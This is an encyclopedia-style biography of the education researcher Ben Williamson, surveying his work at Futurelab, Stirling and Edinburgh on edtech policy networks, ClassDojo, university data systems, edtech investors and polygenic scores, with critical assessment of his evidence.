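# Ben Williamson, researcher of digital education at the University of Edinburgh

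## Education, career in outline and early research at Futurelab

Ben Williamson is a British social scientist who studies how technology companies, data systems and policy organisations shape education. People read him mostly to learn who is behind the technology in classrooms and what they want from it. He knows part of that world first-hand because he spent eight years at an organisation that promoted classroom technology.

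Williamson worked as a researcher at Futurelab, an educational technology laboratory in Bristol, from 2002 to 2010, by his own account in *Testing governance* (2015). He then moved to the University of Exeter and later to the University of Stirling. A profile from his Stirling years on The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, lists both earlier employers without dates. By 2015 he was a lecturer in education at Stirling, where he led the research project Code Acts in Education. He also published his short book *The Future of the Curriculum* after leaving Futurelab. At the University of Edinburgh he has held a Chancellor's Fellowship, which he discusses in Data-Driven Innovation's *Ben Williamson*, and he is now a Senior Lecturer. He is also an editor of the journal *Learning, Media and Technology*, according to the Centre for Global Higher Education's *Ben Williamson*.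 His staff page, the University of Edinburgh's *Dr Ben Williamson*, gives his title but not his degrees or where he earned them.

In Williamson's field, edtech means both the digital products and services that companies and others sell or supply for teaching, learning and running schools and universities, and the industry that makes them. Much research on edtech tests whether a product improves learning, but critical edtech researchers study who makes and promotes the product, for what purposes and with what effects. In an author note, Williamson lists think tanks, philanthropies and venture capital firms among the promoters, as well as businesses.

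Datafication means turning people's activities, such as a pupil's behaviour or clicks, into data that someone can count, compare and act on. A policy network is a group of government bodies, companies, charities and think tanks that together produce and spread a policy. Futurelab belonged to such a network. The Connected Learning Alliance's *Ben Williamson*, another profile from his Stirling years, uses the related phrase "network governance".

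### Futurelab

Nesta, the National Endowment for Science, Technology and the Arts, opened Futurelab in December 2001. Nesta was then a three-year-old public body with a statutory remit to promote talent, creativity and innovation. The Department for Education and Skills provided £3 million, and a consortium led by the University of Bristol won a competition among 14 sites to host the laboratory. The laboratory was to have about 30 core staff.

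The University of Bristol's *NESTA Futurelab launched* describes plans that combined education with industrial policy. Staff would build prototypes of learning software and services, looking five or more years ahead. Few large publishers would pay for such work, and small firms could not wait for it. The prototypes were meant to help teachers and pupils and to make the UK a world leader in the field. Martin Freeth, the chief executive, wanted a "Hollywood of Education" and thought learning software could draw on the appeal of online games. But Ross (2005), who studied the laboratory's first year for a doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics, observed staff trying to decide what it was for and whom it should serve.

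Futurelab later became an independent charity. According to the University of Bristol, Futurelab produced more than 60 research and development projects, including one that overlaid an African savannah on school playing fields. The charity merged with the National Foundation for Educational Research (NFER) in November 2011, after Williamson had left, according to Futurelab's *newsletter issue 83* (2011).

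Williamson described the laboratory's methods in 2015. Its designers treated children and teachers as informants who could tell them what a product needed to do, and they tested nearly every project in small trials with users. Futurelab also did a good deal of forecasting. It commissioned over 60 reviews of evidence for Beyond Current Horizons, a programme funded by the government's schools department, and turned them into scenarios of education in 2025. It and the think tank Demos drew up a "learner's charter" for personalised learning, the idea that the system should adapt to the learner. Williamson concludes that Futurelab helped to build a "sociotechnical imaginary", a term from the sociology of science for a shared picture of a desirable future that technical projects make look attainable. He claims no great influence for it. He wrote this account five years after leaving, as a critic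 of such laboratories, so the texts he wrote while he was there are better evidence for when his doubts began.

### Enquiring Minds

In October 2007 John Morgan, Williamson, Tash Lee and Keri Facer set out the approach of a three-year curriculum project in *Enquiring Minds*, a guide for schools with the same name as the project. They wrote it after two years of work with teachers at Ashton Park in Bristol and Gordano School in Portishead, mostly with pupils aged 11 to 14. Microsoft paid for the project through its Partners in Learning programme.

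Enquiring Minds responded to a gap in the school reform of the day. Reformers wanted pupils to learn how to learn, but rarely discussed what they should learn. Enquiring Minds proposed that pupils choose the content and the teacher adapt to it, but called it unacceptable to leave children without guidance. Work began with a pupil's interest, and the teacher then had to bring in knowledge that the pupil lacked. Some of it would be functional (how to read a map) and some cultural (why people value a landscape). The project put most emphasis on critical knowledge, the kind that lets a pupil explain a housing shortage. Pupils would still use school subjects as tools. An enquiry into better school dinners, for example, might draw on science, economics, geography and history.

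An enquiry had four stages:

1. The teacher draws out what pupils know and care about, for instance by asking which six objects they would take to a desert island.
2. Pupils narrow an interest down to a question they can research, while the teacher reads up on the topic and looks for people and materials that might help.
3. Pupils do the research or make something, with interviews, surveys, experiments or prototypes.
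4. They present the result, if possible to people outside the school. The authors thought too much schoolwork was of the "fridge door" variety, which the teacher sets and marks and the family sticks up at home.

Pupils would need a year to get used to this. In the autumn term the teacher would run short, structured enquiries, and in the spring pupils and teacher would agree on topics together. In the summer pupils would define, plan and finish their own enquiries, and only this last stage counted as Enquiring Minds. Schools were graded just as strictly on five steps, from a single teacher offering a choice of themes to a reorganised timetable for everyone, with the first three steps treated as preparation.

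The authors admit in their foreword that the two schools had not yet achieved the vision, which needed far-reaching changes in school culture, in ideas about teaching and in how teachers and pupils dealt with each other. Some pupils expected teachers to deliver content and were slow to take the lead. Others might not want their social lives brought into lessons. The authors also acknowledge that some of them found it hard to value children's cultures that commerce and celebrity seemed to dominate. Pupils did pursue enquiries into child soldiers, medicine, fashion and animal welfare. But the guide lists only gains in thinking that enquiry "potentially" allows, and its evidence, which consists of classroom episodes and remarks from teachers and pupils, gives some signs that parts of the design could work.

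Four people wrote the guide, so no single sentence in it can count as Williamson's own view. It is still warier than one might expect from a laboratory with a corporate sponsor. The authors write in their notes that the idea of a "knowledge economy" needs to be questioned, and that people have grown suspicious of the word "empowerment". In the main text they describe media corporations as highly effective teachers of consumer culture. They do not apply this point to Microsoft, whose UK director for education contributed an introduction. They also assume that rapid social and technological change obliges schools to change.

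Four years later, Morgan discussed the sponsor in an article also titled *Enquiring Minds* (2011), where he classed the project as "curriculum entrepreneurialism". By his account, the British state sponsored curriculum projects in the 1960s and early 1970s, then took central control of the curriculum in the late 1980s and 1990s. In the 2000s, new brokers, including corporations, think tanks and charities, ran experiments in schools and used the results to press policymakers for wider change. Enquiring Minds fits this description, since its workshops drew teachers from about 100 schools and Microsoft paid for a fourth year so that researchers could follow the innovation's progress.

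Morgan warns that any curriculum of this sort may leave pupils with knowledge that society values less, as when they study comic books instead of the canon. He worries more about the sort of person the project was forming. The researchers had also become uneasy about this, and in their final report they asked whether Enquiring Minds had simply reproduced a social order based on individualism, self-responsibility and enterprising knowledge work. Drawing on a 1974 essay by Douglas Holly, Morgan also suggests that such projects serve businesses that have lost patience with state schooling and want new markets.

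He offers that last argument as something to consider and reports no instance of Microsoft steering the work in the two schools. He bases it on how well the project's language suited what advocates of the new economy were asking for. The question in the final report is stronger evidence of doubt inside the team, because the researchers asked themselves this as the project ended. But Morgan writes of "we as researchers" and does not say what each of them thought.

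### Computer games in schools

Futurelab published a literature review on games and learning in 2003, followed by a small handbook for teachers in 2005. In 2006 it published a report and teaching resources from the Teaching with Games project, for which 924 teachers answered a survey. Williamson was the sole named author of *Computer games, schools, and young people* (Williamson, 2009), a report published that March and commissioned by Becta, then the UK government's agency for technology in education. He aimed to "test out" the hype about games against what teachers did with them, and looked mainly at commercial games designed for entertainment.

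The research took nine months and included a literature review and a roundtable with people from policy, teaching and the games industry. Its main data came from a survey and interviews. The NFER surveyed a statistically representative sample of 1,634 teachers in English state schools, using Futurelab's questions. Two postgraduate researchers interviewed ten teachers and ten small groups of pupils in England, Scotland and Northern Ireland. The team chose interview schools that it already knew were using games, so only the survey findings can be generalised to other teachers, and only to those in England.

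| Survey question | Share of teachers |
|---|---|
| Have used entertainment games in teaching | 35% |
| Would consider using them in future | 60% |
| Never play computer games for leisure | 42% |
| Think games improve motor and cognitive skills | 85% |
| Think games improve higher-order thinking | 65% |
| Think games can lead to antisocial behaviour | 44% |
| Think games improve social skills | 23% |

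Teachers named the cost of games, licences and equipment as the main obstacles, and 56% pointed to a lack of knowledge among teachers. Williamson warns against reading too much into the favourable answers, since far more teachers said games had benefits than had ever tried them in a lesson.

In the interviews he found that teachers used games mainly as a starting point for other work. Pupils about to move up to one secondary school played Guitar Hero, then formed bands, planned tours, worked out the finances and wrote songs. In a primary school, pairs of children explored the sea in Endless Ocean and kept a dive log, and a boy who disliked writing stories produced ten pages. Little of this matched the literature's grand theories that games were ideal learning environments schools could not equal. The teachers were more concerned with the curriculum, parents and how the class got on.

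Williamson describes the effect on relationships between pupils and teachers as perhaps the most significant finding. Pupils who knew the games gained some authority in class, and teachers felt that they got on better with pupils as a result. The evidence is thin, because it comes from a handful of schools already committed to games, and one assistant headteacher supplied much of the testimony. Williamson asks for further study and notes that most teachers in the survey did not think of games as especially social.

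Williamson says the wider literature offers only weak evidence that young people benefit educationally from games, and complains that advocates repeat large claims that often rest on little more than anecdote. One of his examples is Marc Prensky, an American consultant who held that children were "natives" of a digital world and learned more useful things from video games than from school. Williamson objects that children's access to technology varies a great deal. He also cites a survey by Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, in which only 49% of 12- to 15-year-olds agreed that the skills they learned from games were useful in everyday life.

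He also discusses commercial interests. Critics had traced the phrase "Nintendo generation" to Nintendo's own marketing, and he notes the implication that using games in lessons might lend schools' authority to corporate marketing aimed at children. He adds that other scholars reject the idea that children are victims of companies.

By 2009 Williamson was already sceptical of enthusiasts' claims and alert to who profited, but he supported bringing games into schools. He recommended training for teachers, incentives for "games champions", government encouragement for the industry to license titles to schools, and lessons in which pupils learn to judge how commercial interests work. He then thought that better evidence and more discerning use would remedy the hype. Futurelab published another handbook on games in 2010, the year he left.

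## Exeter, Stirling and Big Data in Education

When Williamson moved from Futurelab to the University of Exeter, he again worked on a project with a corporate sponsor. Hewlett Packard provided £18,500 for him to study networks of teachers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The project ran from October 2010 to September 2012, according to the University of Exeter's *Catalyst Initiative 2010*. By January 2014 he was at the University of Stirling, running a seminar series. He was still a lecturer there in January 2018, when the university reposted *‘Big data’ makes an experiment out of education* (2017), his article for the teachers' magazine TES. In it he warned that Scotland's growing demand for school data might let big data companies into public education for profit.

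Williamson's 2009 report on games ended with advice to schools and government. In his main works from his years at Stirling, he gave much less advice and wrote instead about who was designing the future of schooling and what kind of pupil they had in mind.

### The Future of the Curriculum

In February 2011 Williamson described, in *Wikirriculum* (2011), a group of researchers and curriculum developers who were looking for the newest curriculum designs. The MacArthur Foundation, an American philanthropy, supported the group, and its work grew into *The Future of the Curriculum*, which MIT Press published in 2013. Williamson examined six school projects for the book:

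| Project | Place and start | Who set it up or backed it | Main idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening Minds | UK, 1999 | Royal Society of Arts | Themed projects that build "competences" |
| High Tech High | San Diego, 2000 | Local business leaders | Projects that mix technical and academic work |
| New Basics | Queensland, 2000 | State education department | "Futures-oriented" categories for organising the curriculum |
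| Enquiring Minds | Bristol, 2005 | Futurelab, with Microsoft's money | Pupils' own enquiries |
| Learning Futures | UK, 2008 | Innovation Unit and Paul Hamlyn Foundation | School as a "base camp" for learning elsewhere |
| Quest to Learn | New York, 2009 | Two non-profit organisations | Lessons built on the principles of game design |

He also looked at two alliances that campaigned for similar ideas. The Partnership for 21st Century Skills, in the United States, had many technology multinationals among its members. Whole Education, in the UK, was a network of charities and other non-profits.

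Williamson began with what he calls curriculum texts, the guidance, research reports and websites in which a project's creators explain it. He looked for a shared "style of thought" in their recurring terms and explanations, the authorities they relied on, and the kind of teacher and pupil they assumed. He also traced each curriculum's network of people and organisations that paid for it, advised on it or supplied its ideas. The network behind Opening Minds, for example, goes back to 1993, when the British think tank Demos published an essay of that name by Howard Gardner of Harvard. Gardner wanted schools to match the curriculum to each pupil's profile and interests. Six years later the Royal Society of Arts launched the Opening Minds curriculum, with much the same outlook. By early 2012 more than 200 schools ran some version of it, and new ones had to pay a subscription.

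Williamson calls the outlook these projects share "centrifugal schooling". In this vision, learning spreads outwards from the school, its timetable and its subjects into homes, communities, workplaces and the internet, and pupils help to make knowledge instead of receiving it from a teacher or a textbook. Quest to Learn is the clearest example. Its founders saw school as one of many learning spaces in a network. They merged science and mathematics into a domain called "the way things work", in which pupils took systems apart, modified them and invented their own.

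He has several doubts about this vision. Lists of competences, such as teamwork or managing risk, push aside the question of which knowledge is worth teaching, and he cites critics who hold that a curriculum exists to teach what pupils cannot learn from experience. Advocates promised skilled, well-paid jobs in a knowledge economy, but he cites research that found a worldwide surplus of graduates. He is also uneasy about the ideal pupil, the "DIY networked individual", who must treat their own identity as a never-ending project. He does not think the vision is especially new, since *A Nation at Risk*, an American policy report of 1983, already called for a "Learning Society" that reached into homes and workplaces.

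Williamson had connections to some of this material. The MacArthur Foundation funded both his book and Quest to Learn, and the working group included Morgan, his co-author on Enquiring Minds, and two co-authors of a book about Quest to Learn. These connections gave him an insider's view, but promoters wrote most of the evidence he presents. He acknowledges in his conclusion that much of the material is "promotional rather than empirical".

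### How coding entered the National Curriculum

Nesta, which had opened Futurelab, also featured in Williamson's next study. In 2014 England was about to replace ICT (information and communication technology), a school subject that emphasised office skills, with computing, which emphasised computer science and programming. In *Programming power*, a book chapter he wrote that summer, Williamson asked how a cause supported by computing teachers and volunteers had become national policy so quickly.

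He used policy network analysis, a method he took from the education researchers Ball and Junemann. The researcher first identifies the organisations that promote a policy, mostly from their reports, pamphlets and websites. Next come the ties between them: who funds, chairs, commissions or partners whom, and what power each has to influence the decision. Williamson then compared how the various organisations justified the policy, because a volunteer and a venture capitalist may want the same lesson for different reasons. The chain he found runs as follows:

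- In 2010 Computing at School, an association of computing teachers, called for computing to replace ICT. A senior Microsoft researcher chaired it, and Microsoft and Google were among its funders.
- In 2011 Nesta published *Next Gen*, whose authors, two leaders of the videogames and visual effects industries, wanted computer science in the National Curriculum. A government minister had commissioned the report as a review of those industries' skills needs. Eric Schmidt of Google used a lecture in Edinburgh that year to complain that British schools did not teach computer science as standard.
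- In 2012 the Royal Society published a further report on the subject. Microsoft and Google had helped to commission it, by Williamson's account. Volunteers also founded Code Club, which ran after-school clubs in more than 2,000 primary schools two years later.
- In 2013 Nesta, the internet company Mozilla and the Nominet Trust, a funder set up by the registry of .uk web addresses, started a campaign called Make Things Do Stuff. The Chancellor, George Osborne, launched it.
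- In January 2014 came Year of Code. Its chair was a former adviser to the prime minister who now worked at Index Ventures, a venture capital firm. Only one of its advisers came from an explicitly educational organisation.

Williamson concludes that power over education policy is moving to go-betweens such as Nesta and the Nominet Trust, which connect government, companies and charities. His evidence for these connections is good, but it is harder to tell how much any one organisation mattered, because he relies on published documents and does not interview the ministers or officials who made the decision. Several causes might each have been enough to bring about the reform.

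He also concludes that coding lessons teach children to think like programmers, and in particular to assume that social problems have technical solutions. He adds that children who make and share digital content are doing unpaid work for social media companies that profit from it. He concedes that some early enthusiasts wanted coding to give people power over technology. One was the newspaper columnist John Naughton, who argued for coding as part of informed citizenship and later called Year of Code a corporate takeover bid. Williamson doesn't describe any lessons or talk to any pupils in this chapter, so his claims about what children absorb are hypotheses.

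### Code Acts in Education

In the blog post *Coded curriculum* (2012), Williamson observed that people often discussed how digital media affect reading or looking, but rarely how the underlying code produces those effects. A few months later, in *Code Acts* (2013), he wrote that social scientists had begun to study code but had barely researched its influence on learning.

The Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC), a British public funder, then paid for a seminar series called Code Acts in Education. Williamson led it with Richard Edwards and Tara Fenwick at Stirling and Sian Bayne and Jeremy Knox at Edinburgh, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Code acts in education*. The title refers both to how programmers' code makes software act and to how software, as it spreads through daily life, gets people to act in certain ways.

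Grant announced in *Seminar Series* that the organisers planned to look at code in schools, colleges and universities, in everyday life and in learning at work. They invited computer scientists and policymakers as well as social scientists. The first seminar took place at Stirling at the end of January 2014. One speaker there argued for a broad meaning of "coding", in a talk reproduced in DARE Collaborative's *Third space networks* (2014). Rob Kitchin, a geographer whose work on software Williamson often cites, also gave a paper in the series, and Maynooth University noted at the time that five more seminars would follow. The grant paid for discussion, not fieldwork, and the organisers hoped it would lead to a research network and an agenda. They produced an e-book and a report for the ESRC.

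The blog of the same name had its first post in September 2013, according to the University of Southampton's *Ben Williamson Seminar*, four months before the seminars began. Williamson continued the blog after the seminars ended and later wrote there about AI in schools.

### Big Data in Education

Sage published *Big Data in Education* in August 2017. In the book, Williamson set out to explain how data and software were combining with political agendas, commercial interests, philanthropy and science to change how people understand education and intervene in it. His central claim is that data are socially produced and socially productive. People decide what to count and how to classify it, and once a category exists, teachers and pupils start to work towards it.

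After an introduction, two chapters cover the concepts of data, software, code and algorithms. In the next, on government, Williamson argues that analysing data has changed how officials make policy, and that influence is passing to whoever holds the data. Hu (2018), in *Book Review*, gives the example of the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation whose PISA tests now serve as a measure of national school systems. Another chapter traces the growth of education data science.

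Williamson then turns to what he calls the "CompPsy complex", a term from his 2013 book for the alliance of psychology and computer science, and looks at software intended to read pupils' emotions. One product, EngageSense, used a webcam to estimate how engaged a class was from faces and eye movements, and sent the results to the teacher in real time. The following chapter covers devices based on brain science. In the last chapter before the conclusion, he returns to coding and presents coding schemes as a way to turn pupils into "computational operatives and apprentice data analysts".

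Hu admired how Williamson drew on several disciplines, though she noticed that he repeated his main point about data in almost every chapter. She still had practical questions, such as who should regulate the companies and international organisations that now influence policy, and what ethical rules should apply.

Buckingham (2017), in *Learning in the matrix*, was more divided. He found the book "extremely informative" and at times very disturbing, but also frustrating, because so much of the rhetoric it covers is inflated and abstract. Williamson had said he was neither celebrating nor debunking the new technology, and Buckingham wanted more debunking. He found the picture of an all-seeing data system "utterly paralyzing", and complained that the conclusions were for researchers and left teachers with little to do. This last criticism is fair to the book, but less fair to Williamson's work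 as a whole. *Killer Apps for the Classroom?*, his later article for Australian teachers, sets out questions that schools should ask before they adopt such products.

### ClassDojo

Buckingham thought Williamson's analysis of ClassDojo, a free app for managing behaviour in class, showed much more clearly how the rhetoric works in practice. Williamson also wrote a separate article, *Decoding ClassDojo* (2017), about the app. Two British graduates launched ClassDojo in 2011 after moving to Silicon Valley. By 2016 the company reported that more than 3 million teachers and 35 million children in 180 countries were using it.

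Each child has a cartoon monster as an avatar. The teacher taps a phone or tablet to award points, by default for hard work, participating, helping others, teamwork, leadership, or "perseverance and grit", and can also take points away. The app turns the points into a timeline for each child, and the teacher can display the whole class as a leaderboard. Parents can log in to see their child's points, and they receive messages, photographs and videos. In 2016 the company added features for whole schools.

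Williamson traced the app's connections through its website, press coverage and social media. Venture capitalists had invested tens of millions of dollars in it. One of the founders named five people as influences: an economist, two psychologists and two specialists in classroom management. Williamson considers the psychologist Carol Dweck the most important of them. She holds that people do better when they have a "growth mindset", the belief that effort can increase their intelligence. In January 2016 the company joined a Stanford University research centre in producing cartoons about this idea, and by late summer it claimed they had more than 15 million views. A 2013 US Department of Education report on "grit" had already recommended ClassDojo and listed Dweck among its expert informants.

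He calls the result "psycho-policy". The term comes from Friedli and Stearn, who studied British programmes for unemployed people. It covers policies that monitor people's psychological characteristics and try to change their attitudes, beliefs or personality. Governments and bodies such as the OECD wanted schools to develop and measure social and emotional skills, and a US law of 2015 put pressure on schools to report on more than academic results. According to Williamson, ClassDojo helps carry out this agenda without officials having to enter classrooms, because a teacher who awards a point for grit both records and rewards the behaviour.

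The connections are well documented, and the default categories closely match the policy language. But the comparison with programmes for the unemployed is strained, since those involve mandatory activities and Williamson cites no government that made schools use ClassDojo. He also infers that the company was positioning itself to sell education authorities the data they would need to rate schools, though it had spoken only of selling content and premium features.

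He returned to ClassDojo in *Learning in the ‘platform society’*, which examthe app as a social network as well as a behaviour tracker. He and Alasdair Rutherford, a social statistician at Stirling, also wrote *ClassDojo poses data protection concerns for parents* (2017), about risks to children's privacy.

### Documents and classrooms

All these studies are based mainly on documents, which show what promoters intend. Buckingham suspected a wide gap between the promise of total control and the "messiness and improvisation" of real lessons. Williamson had good reason to suspect it too, because he had found in 2009 that teachers' use of games had little in common with the theories about them.

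This hardly matters for part of his work, because classroom observation couldn't show who commissioned *Next Gen* or how ClassDojo came to work with Stanford. An app is also better evidence of classroom practice than a brochure, because its categories and leaderboard are available to every teacher who opens it. But teachers still decide whether to display the leaderboard and what to give points for.

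The objection does count against Williamson's statements about children. He writes that coding "inculcates" pupils into programmers' habits, and that ClassDojo encourages children to understand themselves in terms of their malleable brains. For ClassDojo he cites one classroom study, a doctoral dissertation by Burger (2015). Burger found that when one pupil earned a point, others worked out how to earn one too. This suggests that the rewards influence behaviour, but it does not show that children's view of themselves has changed.

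Williamson gave his fullest answer in *The Future of the Curriculum* (2013), where he granted that only research "on the ground" could show whether the plans worked out as their authors imagined. He proposed studies of how pupils come to understand themselves through different curricula. He also ends the ClassDojo article with a call for more empirical work, but there he mostly wants researchers to trace more of the network around the app, which would not fill the gap.

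Other researchers have studied the people who use ClassDojo. Ackerman, Dillahunt and colleagues examined the experiences of 20 teachers and found unintended effects, including a risk that the app reduces the complicated reasons for a child's behaviour to a simple measure. This supports Williamson's concern with better evidence than he had. Greenhalgh, in *new publication*, describes a study of pupils and school principals, who did not always share the worries of critical edtech researchers. Williamson therefore could not safely infer from the company's documents how pupils and schools would experience the app, though he may still be right about surveillance, since people can be untroubled by something that harms them.

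## Research and collaborators at Edinburgh

In September 2018 Williamson left Stirling for the University of Edinburgh, where he took up a Chancellor's Fellowship, a post that gives researchers more time for research than an ordinary lecturer has. In the Centre for Research in Digital Education's *Welcome to Ben Williamson, Chancellor's Fellow* (2018), he announced plans to study data infrastructure and "intimate data" about students' psychological states, brain activity and genes. Data infrastructure is the linked software, standards, organisations and rules through which schools, universities and governments collect, process and circulate education data. He went on to study both, as well as investors in edtech.

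The fellowship was part of Data-Driven Innovation, an Edinburgh programme that promotes the use of data in government and business. As at Futurelab, he was working inside the kind of enterprise he studied. In his Data-Driven Innovation profile, he accepted that analysing student data might help a university understand its students, but asked what happens when someone reuses the same data to audit and rank courses. He also wanted the university to find uses for student data that would challenge existing performance measures.

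He was still a Chancellor's Fellow in September 2022, according to his author note in *Investigating the financial power brokers behind EdTech* (2022), an essay he co-wrote with Davies, Eynon and others. He later became a Senior Lecturer, the title on his current staff page. The Centre for Research in Digital Education's *Report 2025* (2025) lists him as one of five co-directors under the director, Siân Bayne. Each co-director leads a research theme, and his is Data Society, which covers AI and other data systems in education.

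The Centre grew out of an online master's degree that began in 2006 and a research group that followed in 2009, and it took its present name in 2015. It belongs to Moray House, the university's school of education, but in 2024 it moved into the Edinburgh Futures Institute, where researchers from different disciplines work on data, technology and society. Williamson already knew some of his new colleagues, since he had run the Code Acts seminars with Bayne and Jeremy Knox. All three co-wrote the Centre's 2021 annual report with 21 others.

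### University data systems

Williamson began his work on data infrastructure before he moved to Edinburgh. In March 2018, while still at Stirling, he published *The hidden architecture of higher education*, an article about a new system for collecting statistics on British universities (Williamson, 2018). In it, he asked who was building the system and what they wanted it to do.

The Higher Education Statistics Agency (HESA) had collected student records in much the same way since 1994. In 2016, with a £7.4 million grant from the university funding bodies, it started Data Futures, a programme to replace that system by 2020. Williamson read what the programme published in its first 18 months, including slides, reports and press releases, along with the government and consultants' papers that led up to it.

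He traced the programme back to a 2011 government white paper, which treated students as customers who needed information to choose between universities. The consulting firm Deloitte then drew up proposals for the sector's data, and KPMG, another consulting firm, produced a detailed blueprint in 2015. Universities were sending overlapping data to many organisations, each with its own definitions. Under KPMG's plan, HESA would collect a single standard set, store it in one "data warehouse" and pass it on to the other organisations. In 2017 HESA hired the technology company Civica to build the collection system. Parliament passed a law that year creating the Office for Students, a regulator tasked with promoting competition. Its first chair, Michael Barber, had been chief education adviser to the education company Pearson.

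Much of the article is about parts of the system that look purely technical. A data standard specifies which facts a university must record and how it must classify them, which determines what officials and applicants can later compare. HESA also had to meet international standards for quality management, so, as Williamson points out, it would have to measure how well its own metrics performed.

University managers would see the results on dashboards. HESA already supplied one, Heidi Plus, which ran on commercial software and let a university compare itself with competitors it chose. In early 2018 HESA agreed with *The Guardian* and *The Times* to add their league tables, so managers could look up the year's "highest climbers" and biggest fallers. Williamson expected managers to focus more on whatever the dashboard displayed.

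He concluded that the new infrastructure was a way of carrying out market reform, and that consultants and software firms now shared work that had belonged to the state. In a short version for the LSE blog (2018), he added that the system might open a market for apps that help applicants compare courses as they would prices.

The documents support Williamson's account of the reform's purpose, because the government openly described the new regulator as pro-competition. His case that the data system is a market project is weaker. A government that wanted no competition between universities would still need comparable records, and universities had good reason to want an end to duplicate returns. Williamson reports the savings that KPMG promised but gives them little weight. The article appeared two years before the system was due to start, so his account of how managers would behave is a forecast.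 He called the article an initial analysis and planned to follow the programme over several years.

He has used the same approach since, most recently on the British government's plans for AI tutors, which Downes (2026) summarises in *Prototype testing, scaling, and standardizing AI tutors in schools*.

### Investors and the value of data

Many edtech companies depend on investors' money for years before they make a profit, so their investors have to decide what education will look like in the future. In *Investing in imagined digital futures*, Williamson and Janja Komljenovic examined how investors do this. It was published online in June 2022 and in a journal issue the following year. Komljenovic, who was then at Lancaster University, studies the digital economy of higher education.

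In a case study of one British investment company, they identified two practices that they call "futuring". Investors imagine a future for universities and try to persuade others that it is desirable, and they calculate what their holdings would be worth in that future. Williamson describes both practices in an NEPC blog post, *Valuing Futures*. In a book chapter, *The cloud campus*, he adds that funding decisions build the preferred future into platforms. Start-ups that fit that future get money, while others may never be built. A study of a single company can show how this works but not how far investors influence higher education as a whole, and universities can still decline to buy the platforms.

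Williamson and Komljenovic both use the idea of assetization, which means turning a product, platform or body of data into something its owner expects to earn income from over time. If a company sells a university a program for £60,000, it gets the money once and the university keeps the program. If it instead charges £3 a year for each of 20,000 students, it receives £60,000 every year until the university cancels and loses access. Even if the program is the same, the subscription has become an asset, and an investor can put a price on the company by estimating how long the payments will last.

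Data about students might also be an asset if a company can use them to improve its product or build a new one that universities will pay for. Komljenovic led a project on this question, Universities and Unicorns, funded by the Economic and Social Research Council (a "unicorn" is a start-up valued at over $1 billion). Komljenovic, Hansen and colleagues (2024) wrote the project's report, *Edtech in Higher Education*; Williamson was not a co-author. He and Komljenovic, who had by then moved to the Edinburgh centre, presented research on the subject in January 2025 at Bett, a large edtech trade show in London.

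The project found that student data were much harder to turn into money than the industry promises. Collecting, cleaning and analysing them takes staff and equipment, and universities will not readily pay more for a product just because it runs on data. Most of the companies that the team analysed were struggling to earn anything from user data. *Monetising digital data in Higher Education*, by Komljenovic, Birch and Sellar, examines how start-ups have tried to do so. Williamson had warned at Stirling that companies would enter public education to profit from its data. That may well be why they entered, and a company can do harm by collecting data it never manages to sell, but in universities at least, the profits have been slow to arrive.

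Williamson returned to the subject of investors in 2025 with four co-authors, including Keri Facer, who had worked with him on the Enquiring Minds guide 18 years before. In *Algorithmic futuring*, Williamson, Valladares Celis and colleagues examine the predictive tools that the edtech investment industry uses to decide where education is heading. They argue that such forecasts can help bring about what they predict, because people act on them. In their view, the industry takes advantage of a shortage of public investment to make its own future for education look attractive and achievable.

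With Komljenovic and Kalervo Gulson, he also edited the *World Yearbook of Education 2024*, which covers algorithms, automation and AI in education. One chapter, *Assetisation of higher education's digital disruption* (2023), examines the claim by entrepreneurs and investors that universities are broken and due for the kind of disruption that Uber and Spotify brought to other industries. In the year to October 2025, members of his research theme helped to organise a European conference on critical edtech studies. They also led a study of how people construct "learning futures" for the Centre for Sociodigital Futures in Bristol, which the Economic and Social Research Council funds.

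### Genetic and brain data

Williamson had written about brain science in *Big Data in Education*, but at Edinburgh he paid more attention to genetics. His article *Bringing up the bio-datafied child* (Williamson, 2020) is about the effects of computational biology on education. He examines the techniques researchers use to link people's DNA to their later lives, and the scientific and ethical disputes that have followed.

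The main technique is the genome-wide association study. Researchers compare the DNA of a very large number of people at many points and note which variants are slightly more common among those who, for instance, stayed longer in education. Each variant has a tiny statistical link with the outcome, so they add the links up into a polygenic score:

score = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃ + …

Here x is the number of copies of a variant that a person carries (0, 1 or 2) and b is the strength of the variant's link with the outcome. The score is a prediction from correlations, so it doesn't show whether or how a variant affects learning. A variant may also be more common in families whose circumstances help children to stay at school.

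Some scientists want to use such scores in "precision education", which would tailor teaching to each pupil's psychological, brain and genetic data. The behavioural geneticist Robert Plomin has been prominent in bringing genetics into education. Advocates say that teaching could then be based on evidence about each child, though one quoted by the Connected Learning Alliance (2018) admits that they are "a long way off" from having the information they need. Others have suggested screening young children for ability so that teachers can treat them differently from the start.

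Another behavioural geneticist, K. P. Harden, made a more modest proposal in her 2021 book *The Genetic Lottery* that researchers use polygenic scores when they test whether an education policy works. Researchers can see a policy's effects more clearly if they account for more of the differences that already existed between pupils. The EERA blog, run by the European Educational Research Association, discusses her proposal alongside the others and objects that the scores have problems of accuracy as well as ethics.

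Williamson set out his main worries about precision education in a 2019 talk at Edinburgh. According to the university's summary, he said it would revive disputes over genetic discrimination, attempts to enhance people's minds, and biological reductionism, the habit of explaining people by their biology alone. BOLD's *A biosocial view on precision education* warns instead against treating brains and bodies as things to be "rewired" and "recoded", against governments pressing their own aims on children's biology, and against adding genetic and neural records to data systems that already raise privacy concerns.

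The worry about reductionism is that children will be treated as fixed by their genes, while the worry about "rewiring" is that they will be treated as too easily changed. Both can be reasonable, but they apply to different proposals. The first applies to early screening, because a low score might lower a teacher's expectations of a five-year-old. Inaccuracy also does the most damage in screening, since a score that is informative about averages over thousands of people can be a poor guide to one child. This objection mostly doesn't apply to Harden's proposal, because no teacher would need to see a pupil's score. However, researchers would still have to collect children's DNA, so Williamson's concern about who holds such data fully applies.

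The Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, funded his further work on the subject. He led the project "Biology, data science and the making of precision education" with Jessica Pykett, Martyn Pickersgill and Dimitra Kotouza, who came to the Centre as a research fellow. They studied the organisations, methods and machines behind educational genomics, much as he had studied those behind Data Futures. In a talk that NEPC republished, he called this research highly consequential for education, and controversial.

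The project ended in the year to October 2025, and in 2026 he published another article on how scientists propose to use polygenic scores in policy and teaching. His studies of the field cannot settle whether the scores predict well enough to be useful, which is a question for statisticians and geneticists.

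## Editing a journal and writing publicly about AI in schools

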